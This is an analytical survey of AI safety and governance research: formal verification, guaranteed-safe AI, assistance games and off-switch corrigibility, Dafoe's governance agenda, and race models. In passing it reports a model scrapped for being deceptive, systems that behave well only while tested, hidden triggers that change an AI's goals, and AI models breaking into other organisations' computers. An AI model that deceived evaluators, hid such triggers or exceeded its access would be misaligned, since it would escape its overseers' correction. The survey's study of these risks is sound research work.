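Finally, they hoped that better theories of reasoning and decision-making would make very capable systems more predictable. Several of the papers they cite on this came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of superhuman AI. The institute's researchers now put much more emphasis on policy. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that they expect human extinction if people build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and they call for an aggressive policy response. This suggests that the theory has fallen well behind the systems it was supposed to make predictable, since the institute is the group most closely associated with this line of work.

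### Formal proof has become much cheaper

The bet on verification looks much better in one respect, because AI can now do the laborious part. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. Around 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that in 24 days turned this work into about 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They also had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems they found in the published record.

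The speed surprised even people in the field. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes a team centred on Tsinghua University that had used AI to check four important theorems on the way to the classification. The first had earlier taken 15 people six years, and the team finished all four in about seven months. In early September, one of its members said that a full check of the classification was still a very long way off. Axiom published one less than eight weeks later. Also in September, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had checked Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

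Nobody will read 43 million lines, but people who trust the program that checks the proof need to read only the definitions and the final statement, and judge whether these mean what mathematicians think they mean. This is again the question of validity, which the Tsinghua team found difficult even in mathematics. 韩 lists judging whether a formal version is faithful to its source among the project's four main challenges, and the system passed doubtful cases to humans.

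These proofs remove only part of the problem that Russell and colleagues described. They make it easier to derive a requirement ψ from assumptions φ, but engineers still have to find a φ that is true and a ψ that people would want. Mathematicians agree on what a finite simple group is, but there is no such agreement about what counts as harm. A theorem about groups also requires no assumptions about sensors, traffic or other people. None of the proofs concerns the behaviour of a trained neural network.

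### Guaranteed safe AI

Russell and Tegmark returned to this problem with fifteen co-authors in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which proposes that developers give advanced systems a quantitative safety guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The world model corresponds roughly to φ and the specification to ψ. The guarantee can be a complete proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing power.

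They argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance for dangerous systems. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. In a simpler example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, and Dalrymple and colleagues infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This inference is fairly weak, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of passing the test. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. The inference also assumes that conditions stay the same, though other drivers might become more aggressive once they learn how cautious the car is.

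A world model also rests on assumptions, but it has the advantage that engineers must state them, so others can look for false ones. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. This seems achievable for a system with a narrow job, such as controlling a power station. It is much harder for a general assistant, because the effects of its advice depend on what millions of people do with it.

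The specification is just as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. They suggest using several specifications at once, or learning a range of them. But a learned specification of harm would raise the 2015 question again of whether learned concepts hold up in new situations, and a proof would show only that the system follows the learned concept. They also draw a historical analogy with bridges. A quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers later reduced the rate to under 0.4% by understanding structures better. This supports having a quantitative theory, but the analogy is less helpful for specifying harm, because bridge-builders never needed to define human welfare formally.

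### Do trained values carry over?

Most developers have taken a more empirical approach. They train a model on human judgements and examples of good behaviour, and then test what it has learned. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. He starts by making sure that the AI follows instructions on safe inputs. Its good behaviour then has to carry over to dangerous inputs, where learning by trial and error is too risky.

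The evidence so far is mixed. In experiments with older Claude models, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Documents explaining how Claude should act, and stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits. Training that looked less like the test therefore sometimes carried over better, which gives some hope that models can learn general concepts. It also suggests that relying on a single score is risky. In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour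 only in narrow contexts.

These findings are compatible, because a method can work in one experiment and still be unreliable across the range of things people ask a model to do. Both come from one company, but OpenAI has had trouble as well. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. In this case, the tests revealed the problem while OpenAI could still withhold the model. Corrigibility would matter most for a deceptive model that passed the tests and was already in use.

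### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) presented inverse reinforcement learning as one of several options that might help. Russell later made a version of it the centre of his own programme. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he calls it a mistake to give a machine a fixed objective to optimise, which he terms the standard model of AI. He objects that nobody can list every goal and exception and give each the right weight, as Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) explains. He proposes that machines instead pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what these are, and treat human behaviour as evidence.

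The mathematical version is an assistance game. A human and a robot both act to maximise the human's rewards, but only the human knows what those rewards are. The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of rewards and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. Unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the human knows that the robot is there and can try to teach it.

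This gives a possible route to corrigibility. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the user allows the action when it is good and presses the off switch when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. More generally, if u is the value of the action to the user:

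E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The left side is the value of letting the user decide, and the right side is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better. The robot never does worse by leaving the switch alone, and it does better whenever the user's decision could prevent a mistake.

The result depends on how well the user decides. In this example, let p be the probability that the action is good and q the probability that the user makes the wrong choice. Waiting is worth 10(p − q), and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). Waiting is therefore better only if q < 1 − p, meaning that the user is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 60% confident that the action is good should defer to a user who is wrong less than 40% of the time. If the robot is 99% confident, the user's error rate must be below 1%.

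This is harmless if the robot's confidence is justified, because acting would then serve the user better. But if a robot has ruled out the user's real preferences from the start, no later evidence can correct it. Russell therefore makes the benefit of such robots depend on assumptions about their initial beliefs. This limits the result as a solution to corrigibility, because people most need an off switch when the machine is confident and wrong.

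The computer scientist Conitzer raises a related objection in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*. Even if a very advanced AI wanted to ask people about its decisions, they might understand too little to give useful feedback, much as a dog that has never been abroad couldn't advise its family on whether to move to Japan or Turkey. In the terms of the example, q would be high for the decisions that matter most. Asking would still have some use, because people could answer simpler questions, as the dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk. But if the objection is right, uncertainty alone cannot make human control safe.

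Russell acknowledges other open problems. A machine that watches someone lose at chess, and assumes that people are perfectly rational, would conclude that the player wanted to lose. People disagree with each other. Their preferences also change, so it is unclear whether a machine should help the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035. The machine could also change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. A malicious person could build an unsafe system, and Russell thinks preventing this is no easier than stopping malware.

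Much of the disagreement about assistance games comes from different expectations about how people will build advanced AI. Assistance games fit best with systems that have a separate component for beliefs about human preferences, much like the modular designs that Russell and colleagues hoped to verify. In 2022 Russell thought the field would probably swing back towards such designs over the coming decade and rely less on neural networks trained end to end. That decade is not over, but in December 2026 the leading systems are still large neural networks, and it is hard to identify the part of one that represents its uncertainty about what people want. These systems do usually learn from people's judgements, as Russell wanted, through training on human feedback. But developers do most of that training before release, and the resulting model need not stay uncertain about what people want or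 keep asking them.

Russell has since become blunter in public. In February 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported his warning that the executives' AI race could risk human extinction. When OpenAI scrapped its model that autumn, he said it was about time. According to *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same interview, he now regrets having introduced the term "value alignment", because people take it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want, a goal he considers unattainable. He is restating the argument of his 2022 essay more strongly, rather than despairing of the 2015 agenda: if nobody can specify the goal completely, machines should not act as though somebody had.

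He also called for governments to certify AI models before release, as they do with passenger aircraft, and preferred this to a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development. Certification would put the burden of proof on developers, which Dalrymple and colleagues also want for the most dangerous systems. Regulators know fairly precisely what an aircraft has to do, but for a general-purpose model they would first have to define acceptable behaviour and then decide how much evidence is enough for untested situations.

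## What does Dafoe's agenda ask about AI, politics and institutions?

A certification scheme like the one Russell wants would need a regulator that can refuse approval and AI developers willing to wait for it. Dafoe collected questions about whether such conditions could exist. He sorted them into three clusters and explained these by comparing the field to planning a new city. The technical landscape corresponds to the materials, such as the strength and price of steel. AI politics corresponds to the developers, residents and businesses, who want different things and can harm one another. Ideal governance corresponds to the laws, norms and infrastructure of the best city they could build if they cooperated.

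The analogy shows why the clusters depend on one another, since a master plan is no use if the steel is too weak or the residents block it. But city planners can learn from thousands of existing cities. No society has gone through a transition to advanced AI, so researchers have to rely on forecasts, models and loose historical parallels.

### Four catastrophes

Dafoe names four sources of catastrophic risk. The first is robust totalitarianism, in which rulers use lie detection, cheap sensors, manipulation and autonomous weapons to take power from the public and keep it. The second is great-power war, which could follow if AI gave a large advantage to whoever struck first, or if a country facing a rival's rapid rise preferred to fight early. War could also start by mistake, because automated systems might escalate a crisis faster than people could manage it. The third is superhuman systems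 that are not fully aligned with human values, which could cause human extinction. The fourth is competition, which could erode what people value even if humanity avoids the other three.

This last danger is the least familiar, and it can arise without anyone misusing an AI system or any system failing. For example, a newspaper whose editors care about accuracy might face automated rivals that publish within seconds. If the editors keep checking their stories, they lose their readers, and if they stop, the paper survives but gives up the accuracy that made it worth running.

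Dafoe (2018) calls harms of this kind systemic risks, and he later called them structural. He gives a military example in an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. Nuclear powers rely on submarines and mobile launchers that an enemy cannot find, so that they can always retaliate. Better sensors and image analysis might reveal most of these weapons, and faster missiles would leave less time to decide how to respond. Each side would then have more reason to fear a first strike, even if every sensor worked perfectly. Dafoe thought that more data, sensors and computing power could bring this about without further progress in algorithms.

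Dafoe treats all four risks as negative externalities, meaning harms to people other than those who cause them. Suppose a company would earn an extra $50 billion by launching a system three months early, but rushing adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, twice the gain, but nearly all of it falls on other people, so the early launch still looks profitable to the company. The usual remedy of making those responsible pay for the damage works badly here, because no company could pay $100 trillion and nobody would be alive to sue after human extinction. Many of the victims would also live in other countries or belong to later generations.

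The idea of an externality fits a catastrophe that a developer causes through haste, because the developer did not want it to happen. It fits less well when a dictator uses AI to control the population, because control is his aim. Making him take account of the harm would not deter him, and only limits on his power would help.

Dafoe writes that the right institutions, which he considers close to necessary and sufficient, could plausibly eliminate these risks. One of his comparisons suggests that this is too much to hope for. He compares aligning AI to regulating companies so that their pursuit of profit serves the public. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests even though it employed people with common sense and its regulators were about as intelligent as its managers. Dafoe uses such scandals to show that AI could be harder to govern than companies are, but they also show that even mature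 institutions only reduce the harm.

### How quickly could new capabilities arrive?

Dafoe begins the technical cluster by asking whether AI will improve suddenly across many tasks at once, because much of the other work depends on the answer. If superhuman hacking, persuasion and engineering all arrive within a few months of each other, there is little point in studying which will come first.

Many tasks may depend on the same capability. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, brought progress in image recognition, translation, speech and games, which had seemed to be separate problems. In the 2018 interview, Dafoe suggested that a good general model of the world could have a similar effect.

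Progress may also depend on several inputs that are of little use without one another. Dafoe illustrates this with a small function:

f(X, Y, Z) = MIN(X, Y, Z)

Suppose progress in AI equals whichever is lowest of algorithms, data and computing power. If algorithms are at 0 and the other two are at 1, progress is 0, and raising algorithms to 1 immediately raises progress to 1. Dafoe calls this an unjammed bottleneck. If algorithms and data are both at 0 and computing power is at 1, the computing power is an overhang, a reserve that has no effect until the other inputs catch up. A larger reserve allows a larger jump. For example, if a breakthrough takes algorithms from 1 to 100, progress only doubles when data and computing power are both at 2, but it rises a hundredfold when both are at 100.

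The MIN function probably exaggerates such jumps, because it doesn't allow one input to replace another. Developers can often make up for a weaker algorithm with more computing power. They would then already be using part of the reserve, so a breakthrough would release less of it.

AI could also speed up AI research, which is the feedback behind an intelligence explosion. Suppose each improvement leads to another that is *a* times as large. If *a* is 0.5, the improvements never add up to more than twice the first. If *a* is 1.1, twenty improvements add up to about 57 times the first, and the total keeps growing. Dafoe notes that a number like *a* would have to stay above 1 for highly recursive self-improvement. It could fall below 1 if further improvements quickly became harder, which Bostrom's account also allows.

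A capability that developers reach gradually could still spread suddenly. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that training a system at the time took between 1 million and 100 million times as much computing power as running it. A developer who had just trained the first AGI might therefore be able to run 10 million copies on the same computers.

Sceptics reply that technology usually advances gradually, unevenly and in many places at once. If they are right, some transformative capabilities will arrive long before others, and the nature of the early ones matters. Dafoe calls a technology defence-biased if attacking takes more resources than defending for a given goal, and offence-biased if the reverse is true. Defence bias makes a world with several powers more stable, because each can protect itself with fairly few resources. A technology is destruction-biased if it makes value easy to destroy,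 even for people who could not capture it. First-mover advantages reward whoever develops or uses a capability early, so they encourage haste, and in the extreme case they could let the leader dominate the world.

Such properties are hard to establish by general reasoning. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that narrow defensive systems would beat general AI, because specialised systems outperform general ones. Dafoe points out that the same argument favours narrow systems built for attack, so general AI might survive only behind massive defences. He also asks whether AI could help rivals cooperate, for example by mediating disputes or checking, without exposing either side's secrets, that both are keeping an agreement.

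### What would safety cost?

The political problem is much easier if making AI safe takes few resources. Dafoe therefore wants researchers to work out a safety production function, which would show how much safety a developer gets from given amounts of money, talent, computing power and testing time. Other inputs include limits on what a system can do and norms that encourage people to report risks. He sorts existing views by the resources needed to prevent a catastrophe reliably, compared with those needed to develop the system, but does not estimate the function himself.

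| View | Cost of safety relative to development | For a system that costs $10 billion | What this means for governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–10% | $100 million to $1 billion | Probably manageable without radical new institutions |
| Medium | 10–100% | $1 billion to $10 billion | Depends heavily on developers' incentives |
| Hard or near impossible | More than 100% | More than $10 billion | May require extreme solutions |

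People who hold the medium view disagree about those incentives. Some think they are already good enough, just as companies already have reason not to build bridges that fall down. Others expect them to improve after a few accidents lead to lawsuits and regulation, or think that humanity will cope imperfectly, as it has with nuclear weapons. The pessimists expect overconfidence and the pursuit of profit and power to outweigh caution. Dafoe notes in a footnote that people can learn from accidents in this way only if recoverable accidents come before unrecoverable ones.

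Performance lost to safety precautions also matters more when small differences in performance bring large rewards. A precaution that makes a system 5% worse does its developer little harm if customers hardly notice, but a great deal if the best system takes the whole market.

The scale treats money and time alike, although they have different political consequences. A rich developer may be able to spend 50% more money, but not an extra year if its lead is only a few months. In a 2017 talk in Boston, Dafoe presented the conjecture that alignment might be fairly easy if developers had enough time to test the final system, as companies test a drug, and almost impossible if they did not. Bostrom's 2026 case for a pause just before deployment rests on a similar idea. When the moderator objected that people have argued about the good life for thousands of years, Dafoe replied that the conjecture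 was only about whether one person who knew what they wanted could build a machine to pursue it.

At the top of the scale, percentages are not very informative, because more money may not produce a method that works. If it doesn't, institutions would have to hold development back. Yet in the 2017 talk Dafoe called stopping AI progress politically infeasible, but in the agenda a year later he did consider monitoring AI projects closely enough to shut them down.

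### Who gains power?

In the politics cluster, Dafoe first asks how AI will change the balance of power within countries. Dictators have always needed soldiers, and he told Wiblin and Harris that many authoritarian governments fell because the army would not fire on citizens. Autonomous weapons could remove this check by carrying out a dictator's orders without soldiers. The people needed to build and maintain the weapons could still refuse, but there would be far fewer of them, and they would not have to face the citizens.

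Dafoe thinks that surveillance through search queries, emails, face recognition and location data may soon reveal enough about people's behaviour and intentions to strengthen authoritarian rule. The same tools could also help to enforce an agreement on AI or stop someone from building a weapon that could destroy the world. He hopes that cryptography can reduce the conflict between surveillance and privacy. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to analyse data without decrypting it, so the police could search private messages for evidence of a crime and see only the result. However, somebody must still decide what to search for, and a government that had made protest a crime could use the method to find protesters.

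Other tools would help citizens. Many Americans who like a small party do not vote for it because it has no chance of winning. Software might let them promise to vote for it if 40% of the electorate did the same. Dafoe also imagines personal AI advisers to help people take part in politics, but he expected these to arrive relatively late because they would need something close to AGI. Governments would then have better means of control years before citizens had comparable help. That order looks less certain now that people widely use general-purpose AI assistants.

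AI could also concentrate power by concentrating wealth. Income from capital goes to fewer people than wages do, so inequality grows when machines shift income from workers to owners. Suppose the richest tenth of a country receive 30% of all wages and 80% of all income from capital. They receive half of the country's total income if wages make up 60% of it, and three quarters if wages fall to 10%. Governments could redistribute the gains, but if AI companies can easily move abroad, countries may compete to tax them less. Dafoe asks whether a global tax system could prevent this.

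Voters' response is hard to predict. Dafoe cites an analysis of survey data from 17 European countries in which people with more automatable jobs supported redistribution more strongly. Other studies he cites link exposure to automation with support for nationalist and radical-right parties in Europe, and for Donald Trump in 2016. These findings are correlations, and they suggest quite different political reactions to automation.

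Public opinion can also change policy abruptly. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies already knew about Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower's administration tried to persuade the public that the launch was not very significant. But within months, the United States changed its technology policy and founded the military research agency now called DARPA. Dafoe wants researchers to anticipate "Sputnik moments" for AI, partly because they could lead to hasty regulation.

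Dafoe thought the closest thing so far was the victory of the AI company DeepMind's program AlphaGo over a champion of the board game Go, though mainly in East Asian countries where people esteem the game. It was also such a moment for him. He told Wiblin and Harris that he used to reassure friends that there was still time because machines were worse than humans at Go. He had planned to start working on AI once he had tenure, but after AlphaGo's victory he contacted Bostrom instead of waiting.

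Dafoe expects AI nationalism, in which governments build up their own AI companies and protect them from foreign competitors. A company with a good AI service attracts customers, whose data help it improve the service and attract more customers. Such a service is also expensive to develop but cheap to provide to each additional customer. A few companies could therefore capture most of the profits, and countries without such a company might give up on free trade. In 2017, Dafoe asked what France or Saudi Arabia would do without a Google or an Amazon of their own. He thinks these economic questions will matter less once AI has clear military value, because security concerns will then dominate. He therefore turns to races, international bodies and state control of AI research.

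### What would good governance look like?

Dafoe calls ideal governance the least developed cluster, in both his document and the wider field. He argues that people can steer events better if they know what they want, and that rivals will cooperate more readily if they share an appealing vision. He also wants to establish good principles while the stakes are relatively low. For example, people might agree to share the wealth from AI before they know who will gain it, whereas the winner might refuse later.

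*AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, a later set of slides by Dafoe, presents a concrete version of this idea called a windfall clause. Companies would promise to distribute their profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year, to all of humanity. The promise costs almost nothing while such profits are remote, but a company that did make a trillion dollars would have a strong incentive to break it and plenty of money to defend itself in court. The slides also add a fourth cluster, policy, for turning long-term goals into near-term action, on which the 2018 agenda offered officials little guidance.

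The questions about values concern what different groups want from AI, and how to avoid large mistakes while people are still learning what they should want. The questions about institutions concern how to prevent both capture by a dictator and the tyranny of a majority. Dafoe recommends recruiting political scientists, who have long studied elections, courts and federalism, instead of trying to reinvent good government. In 2017, Dafoe suggested that any organisation developing advanced AI should have a constitution based on the common good, enough transparency for outsiders to check that it follows this constitution, and a peaceful way to replace its leaders.

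Dafoe also wants a simple positive vision, because quarrelling over shares of the benefits would be foolish if it made it less likely that there would be any benefits to share. In a footnote, he tentatively suggests the name "Paretotopia".

Dafoe sees a tension between security and autonomy. Preventing anyone from deploying a dangerous system might require central control of AI development or extensive surveillance, which could lead to the totalitarianism he fears. He therefore asks which arrangement would work with the least intrusion. The answer depends on the technical facts. If AI is easy to make safe and attacks are easy to defend against, loose cooperation among several powers could be enough. If a small group could destroy the world with a few computers, even very intrusive monitoring might fail.

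### The 2018 paper on policy for superintelligence

Dafoe also worked on ideal governance with Bostrom and Carrick Flynn. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a book chapter largely completed by 2018, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) try to describe good policy without choosing one moral or political theory. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's current priorities, whatever those are. If someone now gives economic equality an emphasis of X, the special circumstances Y should change this to f_Y(X). They call this mapping a vector field because it gives a direction of change from many starting points.

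| Area | What deserves more emphasis than usual |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Rapid progress, AI safety, the ability to stabilise the world in an emergency, little turbulence |
| Allocation | Benefits for everyone, at least minimal generosity, continuity |
| Population | Protecting digital minds from mistreatment, coordinating the creation of new ones |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding, speed and decisiveness, adaptable rules |

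Bostrom and colleagues argue that everyone should share in the benefits of AI because everyone shares the risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still be exposed to the danger, so fairness requires that she also receive a share of the gains. They extend this argument to other risky activities, and suggest compensating people for the risk itself when compensation after a disaster would be impossible, which partly addresses the problem that nobody could pay compensation after an extinction.

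Bostrom and colleagues argue that in a very rich world, whether a rich state gives away 1% or 10% matters less than whether it gives anything at all, because even a small share could do a great deal of good. Giving everyone alive in 2018 an income of $40,000 a year with 5% of world output would require an economy of about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its size in 2017, or roughly six doublings. Those would take around 210 years at the pace of the past century, when output per person doubled about every 35 years, but six years if the economy doubled every year, as Hanson thinks possible after machines reach human level.

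Other familiar principles may need to change. If digital minds could vote and copy themselves, a group could win elections by creating more voters. A democracy would have to deny some of them an equal vote, restrict the creation of new ones, or let people buy political power by paying for copies. Consent would also mean less if an AI could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person's agreement might then count only if they had their own AI adviser.

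The vector field approach is most useful when all its aims favour the same policies. But rapid progress can conflict with safety, and emergency powers to stabilise the world can conflict with continuity. Resolving such conflicts requires deciding how much weight each aim deserves, which is the kind of dispute the method was meant to avoid.

Continuity is not neutral either. Bostrom and colleagues include it partly because many people would dislike a future in which their present wealth and power no longer mattered. They concede in a footnote that, leaving social disruption aside, randomly swapping everyone's position would on average benefit the poor at the expense of the elite. They answer that people who favour redistribution generally want less inequality, not new people at the top. Many egalitarians do want that, but someone with very little to lose could still prefer the random swap.

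### Dafoe's later views

Ideal governance is only useful if people have some control over technology, and Dafoe had doubts about that control long before he worked on AI. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had written his master's thesis on technological determinism, broadly the view that technology drives social change more than people's choices do. One of his cases was Japan, whose rulers deliberately limited technological development for centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steam warships, and Japan had to open to trade. Within 15 years, it had a new government that was hurrying to catch up. Dafoe concluded that military and economic competition limits how far a society can choose its own path.

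Dafoe has since become director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he argued that military and economic competition forces people to adopt technologies. Once one group uses a technology to gain an advantage, he said, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. He was responding to the view of some historians that technology gives people options but does not force them to do anything.

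Dafoe thinks people may still be able to influence who develops a technology, how they develop it and what they use it for first, so not every outcome is inevitable. As an example of a lasting choice, he mentions the straight boulevards of Paris, which made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. He wants reformers to concentrate on choices like these and avoid efforts that competition would cancel out.

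His explanation still leaves room for governance. Japan could hold back technology for as long as no stronger rival interfered, so the pressure came from competition and not from the technology alone. If governments can agree to limit competition, they can weaken that pressure. Dafoe argued in the interview for coordinated international governance because the policies of individual companies would not be enough.

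Dafoe's job at a leading AI company may give him an interest in calling AI unstoppable, but it does not explain his view, which he already held as an academic in 2017. His own earlier work suggests a better objection. In 2018 he warned that talk of an arms race can help to start one, because each side reacts to what it thinks the other believes. Talk of inevitability could also be self-fulfilling, by persuading developers that restraint is pointless. Dafoe answers such critics by saying that reformers would waste their efforts if they had a naive picture of what is possible. This is a good reason to study how strong the pressure is, but not to assume that it is irresistible.

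Dafoe has become more cautious about relying on AI to help people cooperate. In 2025 he examined what he calls the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis, that AGI systems will be so good at cooperating that they will solve the world's coordination problems. If this were true, people could concentrate on making AI safe and leave much of the politics to these systems.

Dafoe gave several reasons for doubt. Human negotiators have similar biology and fairly predictable goals, so they can often understand one another's intentions. Few people would stake a whole company on a coin toss that would either double its value or destroy it, but an AI might. One AI system might also contain a hidden trigger that would completely change its goals, and another system could miss the trigger even after inspecting the first system's internal workings. Cooperation can also harm those left out of it, as when companies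 agree to fix prices. People would therefore still need institutions to decide which kinds of cooperation to allow, even if machines were very cooperative.

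## Why did competition between developers become a central concern?

Competition became a central concern because it could make developers careless even when they understand how dangerous an AI system could be and know that a catastrophe would harm them too. Bostrom describes this race dynamic in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. If several projects are close to building the first superintelligence, and the winner will gain far more than the others, each may cut back on safety to improve its chances.

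Bostrom (2014) gives competition between developers a few pages, but it takes up most of Dafoe's (2018) discussion of international security. Dafoe defines a technology race by the large gains from being ahead of others. A company that doubles its sales is better off even if its rivals do the same, but one that files a patent a week after a rival may get nothing for years of work. Dafoe expects competitors in such a race to sacrifice safety, and perhaps also transparency, accountability and democracy. He worries that safety may require little more than a high degree of caution before deployment. If so, new safety techniques will help little as long as competition leaves developers too little time to use them.

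### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had already modelled the idea mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down. The AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

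Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e). It can also overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ. Overtaking pays when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as possible, because it gains nothing from a disaster. But if it goes above Δ/e, the second team will overtake it. Losing would be worse for the leader than winning at Δ/e, since the rival's AI would be less safe and worth less to it. The leader therefore chooses

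s = min(1, Δ/e)

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a safety just under 0.2, which is a poor prospect but better than the 0 it would get if the leader succeeded. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and briefly sketch the reasoning. In both examples the second team never overtakes, but the leader gives up much of its safety to prevent it from doing so.

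To find the average risk, they draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A larger μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
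| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. More surprisingly, the risk is lower when teams don't know where they stand. A team that doesn't know its position gains little from a small cut in safety, because the cut would change the result only if the race were very close. Teams that can see they are nearly tied know that a small cut would decide the race.

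There are exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for all teams to know every team's capability than for each to know only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak.

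Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, building trust between them, and steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. The last recommendation applies Bostrom's principle of differential technological development within AI.

Dafoe reasoned that if close races are the most dangerous, it is arguably better for the leaders to stop their capabilities from spreading. This conflicted with the strong ethos of openness among AI researchers at the time. But he also asked whether the premise about close races was robust, and cited another model in which a race is most intense when the competitors are far apart.

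### Does safety really slow developers down?

Brundage doubted the basic assumption that safety reduces performance. *Superintelligence 28*, an instalment of the online reading group on Bostrom's book, reproduces his comments. He thought many researchers care about safety, that customers may reward ethical companies, and that a system designed to work closely with people might need to be safe to be useful. Better AI companies could then invest heavily in safety out of self-interest.

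A small change to the model shows how much depends on this. Let a team's score be c − ks, where k is the cost of safety in lost performance. By the same reasoning as before, the leader chooses

s = min(1, Δ/(ke))

Halving the performance that teams lose to safety precautions therefore reduces risk as much as halving the enmity between them. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, either change lowers the risk from 70% to 40%. If precautions don't reduce performance, every team chooses full safety and the problem disappears.

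OpenAI's record supports both sides. The deceptive model it scrapped in 2026 would also have been a bad product. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. Months later, OpenAI's models were breaking into other organisations' computers. Brundage's argument is probably stronger for faults that customers notice than for rare dangers or harm to people who never bought the product.

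One reader in the group objected that Brundage's point should not change anyone's priorities. The reader argued that companies with reason to be safe will need little help, so people should concentrate on cases where incentives work against safety. This is sensible advice for choosing what to work on, but it does not help estimate how dangerous AI development is overall, because that depends on how common those cases are.

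### Can talk of a race create one?

*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. Either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh discuss what researchers can do about these risks, and look for other ways of framing the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration.

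In the model, talk of a race can do harm in two ways. It can raise enmity by persuading each side that the other's success would be a disaster, and it can make the lead look smaller than it is. If enmity is 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead but believes the lead is 0.1 will choose a safety level of 0.1, but could have chosen 0.3 without being overtaken.

There are still good reasons to discuss a race. If developers are competing, silence will not stop them, and nobody can negotiate an end to a race without mentioning it. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's argument counts mainly against exaggeration and against treating a rival's victory as the worst possible outcome. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who see a rival's victory that way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

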